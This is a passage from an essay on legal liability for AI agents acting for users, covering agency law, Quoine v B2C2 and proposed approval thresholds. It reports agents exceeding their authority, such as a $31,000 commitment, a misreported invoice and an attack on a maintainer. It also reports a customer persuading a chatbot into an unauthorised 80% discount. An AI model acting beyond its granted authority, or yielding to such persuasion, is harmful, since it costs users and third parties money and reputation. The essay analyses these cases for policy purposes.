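The comparison with contractors has a weakness. A client can fairly escape liability for a contractor's methods partly because the injured person can sue the contractor. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so Yao has to put the developer in its place. But a product liability claim against the developer may fail too. Herbosch notes that American product liability does not cover purely financial loss, which is what Heyneman suffered. Yao also accepts that the framework is untested against court decisions, and that users may become so used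 to approval requests that they stop reading them.

Herbosch reaches a similar division of responsibility by asking which rules would give each side the right incentives. Developers would be strictly liable to the users who chose their agents, but would owe less if the user had been careless. The more a developer told users about an agent's limits, the more care it could expect from them. This would give developers a reason to explain those limits clearly, though Herbosch concedes that developers cannot fully describe behaviour they cannot predict.

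### What agency law offers

Agency law has long governed people who act on behalf of others. The person who acts is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. When an estate agent lets a flat for its owner, for example, the owner is the principal.

An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has agreed to, expressly or by implication. It has apparent authority to do what the principal has led outsiders to believe it may do. Either kind can bind the principal to a contract.

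Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies these ideas to a small UK business's customer service chatbot. According to a social media post, a customer spent an hour persuading the chatbot to offer an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The chatbot had no actual authority to give discounts, and the business cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should generally bind businesses to their chatbots' promises, because customers cannot tell which promises the business has authorised. This customer's case is weaker than most, because having to argue for an hour to get 80% off gave them good reason to suspect that the offer was a mistake.

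Reasonable reliance therefore matters again under apparent authority, but the reliance is the outsider's. In Heyneman's case, the Davos organisers could have argued that by letting the agent negotiate for him, he led them to believe it could agree to pay. He could have replied that sensible organisers would confirm a $31,000 commitment with him, especially if they knew they were dealing with software.

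Human agents also owe their principals duties to follow instructions, take care and put the principal's interests first. If agents exceed their authority, the principal can sue them for disobedience, and the outsider they dealt with can sue them for claiming a power they did not have. An AI system can't owe these duties or pay damages, because it is not a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of this area, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent.

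Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an AI agent follows its developer's instructions as well as its user's. A human agent who served two principals with conflicting interests would normally need the consent of both.

Under vicarious liability, employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers were careful. Mishcon de Reya report that the Taskforce does not think this doctrine can apply to an AI system, because it makes one person answer for another person's wrongs. American law may be more flexible. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend the doctrine to AI agents acting for designers or users.

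A company that supplies an AI system can be an agent in the ordinary sense. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as an employer's agent. Workday is a legal person, so it can owe duties and pay damages.

The principal's duty to supervise is the easiest to apply to AI agents. A business can choose a suitable agent, limit its powers and review its log, and a court can ask whether the business did these things carefully.

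### Whose knowledge counts in an automated contract

When a human agent makes a deal, the law usually treats the principal as knowing what the agent knows. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two computer programs make a contract without any human being aware of it.

B2C2 used an automated program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. According to Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen, wrote the program in June 2016 and included "deep prices" to protect the firm in uncertain markets. One deep price offered 1 ether for 10 bitcoin. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's software left the exchange with almost no other offers. The exchange then automatically bought ether for customers who had borrowed to trade, and matched their orders with B2C2's offer. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about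 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had mistakenly believed they would trade near the market price. The court asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known, at any point between writing the program and the trades, that only somebody making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. Four of the five judges found that he was not, so B2C2 won.

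The majority refused to imagine what two human traders would have said to each other face to face, because both sides had chosen to trade automatically and had not bargained for a right to review the results. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would instead have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades.

The majority's approach is harder to apply to modern AI agents. The majority designed it for deterministic algorithms, which Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines as programs that always give the same output for the same input and cannot develop their own responses. Boonen had chosen the price himself, so examining his state of mind made sense.

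Suppose a shop mistakenly prices a £900 laptop at £9, and an AI agent told to find bargains orders 50 while its user is asleep. Neither the user nor anyone at the developer knew about the mistake, so under the majority's test the user might be able to keep the laptops. Under Mance's test the user probably could not, because any reasonable buyer would recognise the error. The majority would also count anything the user learned before the contract was made, so a user who woke up, saw what the agent was doing and let it continue could not claim ignorance.

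### Four ways to draw the line around actions

A rule for agents could depend on what the system can do to people's money, records and legal rights.

Authority granted means the permissions an agent has. A regulator can read the list of permissions before the agent is released, and a user can remove some of them. But permissions are often broad enough to cover both minor and consequential actions. For example, an agent with access to an email account can accept a lunch invitation or a sponsorship contract.

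A line based on reversibility would let agents do work that somebody can easily correct. An American can usually fix a wrong deduction by filing an amended return. But a married couple who filed jointly generally cannot switch to separate returns after the deadline, and money sent to a fraudster may be gone within minutes. A correction can also be expensive, as it was for the photographer.

The size of the possible loss is easier to express as a number. A $200 spending cap would have prevented the Davos commitment, but not a flaw that cost 100,000 users $150 each, or $15 million in total. It also would not have stopped the attack on the software maintainer, which cost nothing to publish.

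Exposure of third parties is the only one of the four that directly covers the photographer and the maintainer. Its weakness is that almost everything an agent does affects somebody. Lawmakers would need to limit it to certain acts, such as publishing claims about a person, reporting them to an authority or taking their money.

The table applies these lines to the illustrator's tax assistant.

| Line | Explains the rule | Recommends the claim | Files the return |
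|---|---|---|---|
| Authority granted | None | None | It can sign, file, report and pay |
| Reversibility | She can ignore the answer | She can leave out the claim | She can usually amend the return, but may not recover a misdirected payment |
| Possible loss | About $600, if she acts on a mistake | About $600, if she follows the advice | Up to everything in the accounts it can reach |
| Third parties | Affected only if she acts | Affected only if she acts | Affected directly, as the photographer was |

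The lines barely distinguish between explaining the rule and recommending the claim, although the recommendation is more likely to lead her into a mistake. Reliance separates them much better. The explanation belongs in tier 1. The recommendation belongs in tier 2 if the company expects her to check it, and in tier 3 if the company promises that the claim is ready to use.

### Where a mixed rule would switch

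A mixed rule could therefore keep the reliance tiers as long as a person makes the decision. It would switch to limits on the agent's actions once the system can take a step with legal or financial effect without a person approving it.

UK law on self-driving cars already has a switch of this kind. According to a policy brief by the think tank interface, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 means that the person in charge of the car is not criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode. Responsibility for such offences moves to the company behind the system, so the same person can be under both sets of rules on one journey.

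For the tax agent, the switch should come after it prepares the return and before it files, reports or pays. If it shows the illustrator a draft and waits, she is still deciding whether to act on advice, and the reliance tiers apply. If it goes ahead alone, all four lines become useful. The company should limit what the agent can spend, require approval for acts that are hard to undo, and check reports about other people against the original documents. Comparing the report with the photographer's invoice would have caught the extra zero.

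Requiring a user to approve every step would make the agent almost pointless. Suppose the agent takes 400 steps in a year, most of them sorting receipts. If the user spent 30 seconds approving each one, she would need more than three hours. If the agent stopped only for the six steps that file, report or pay, she could spend five minutes on each and finish in half an hour. She would also be more likely to read what she was approving.

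Companies could try to avoid the switch the way they use general disclaimers with chatbots, by adding an approval button that people click without reading what they are approving. A regulator could test for this by giving volunteers a few wrong actions to approve, such as filing a report that someone was paid $40,000 when they received $4,000. If most volunteers approved the wrong actions, clicking the button would not count as a human decision, and the rules on actions would still apply.

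Some users will knowingly turn the approvals off. Yao would let this reduce the user's compensation if the warning was specific and the user understood the risk. That seems fair to the illustrator, who chose convenience. But that choice should not reduce what the photographer receives, because he never agreed to the risk.
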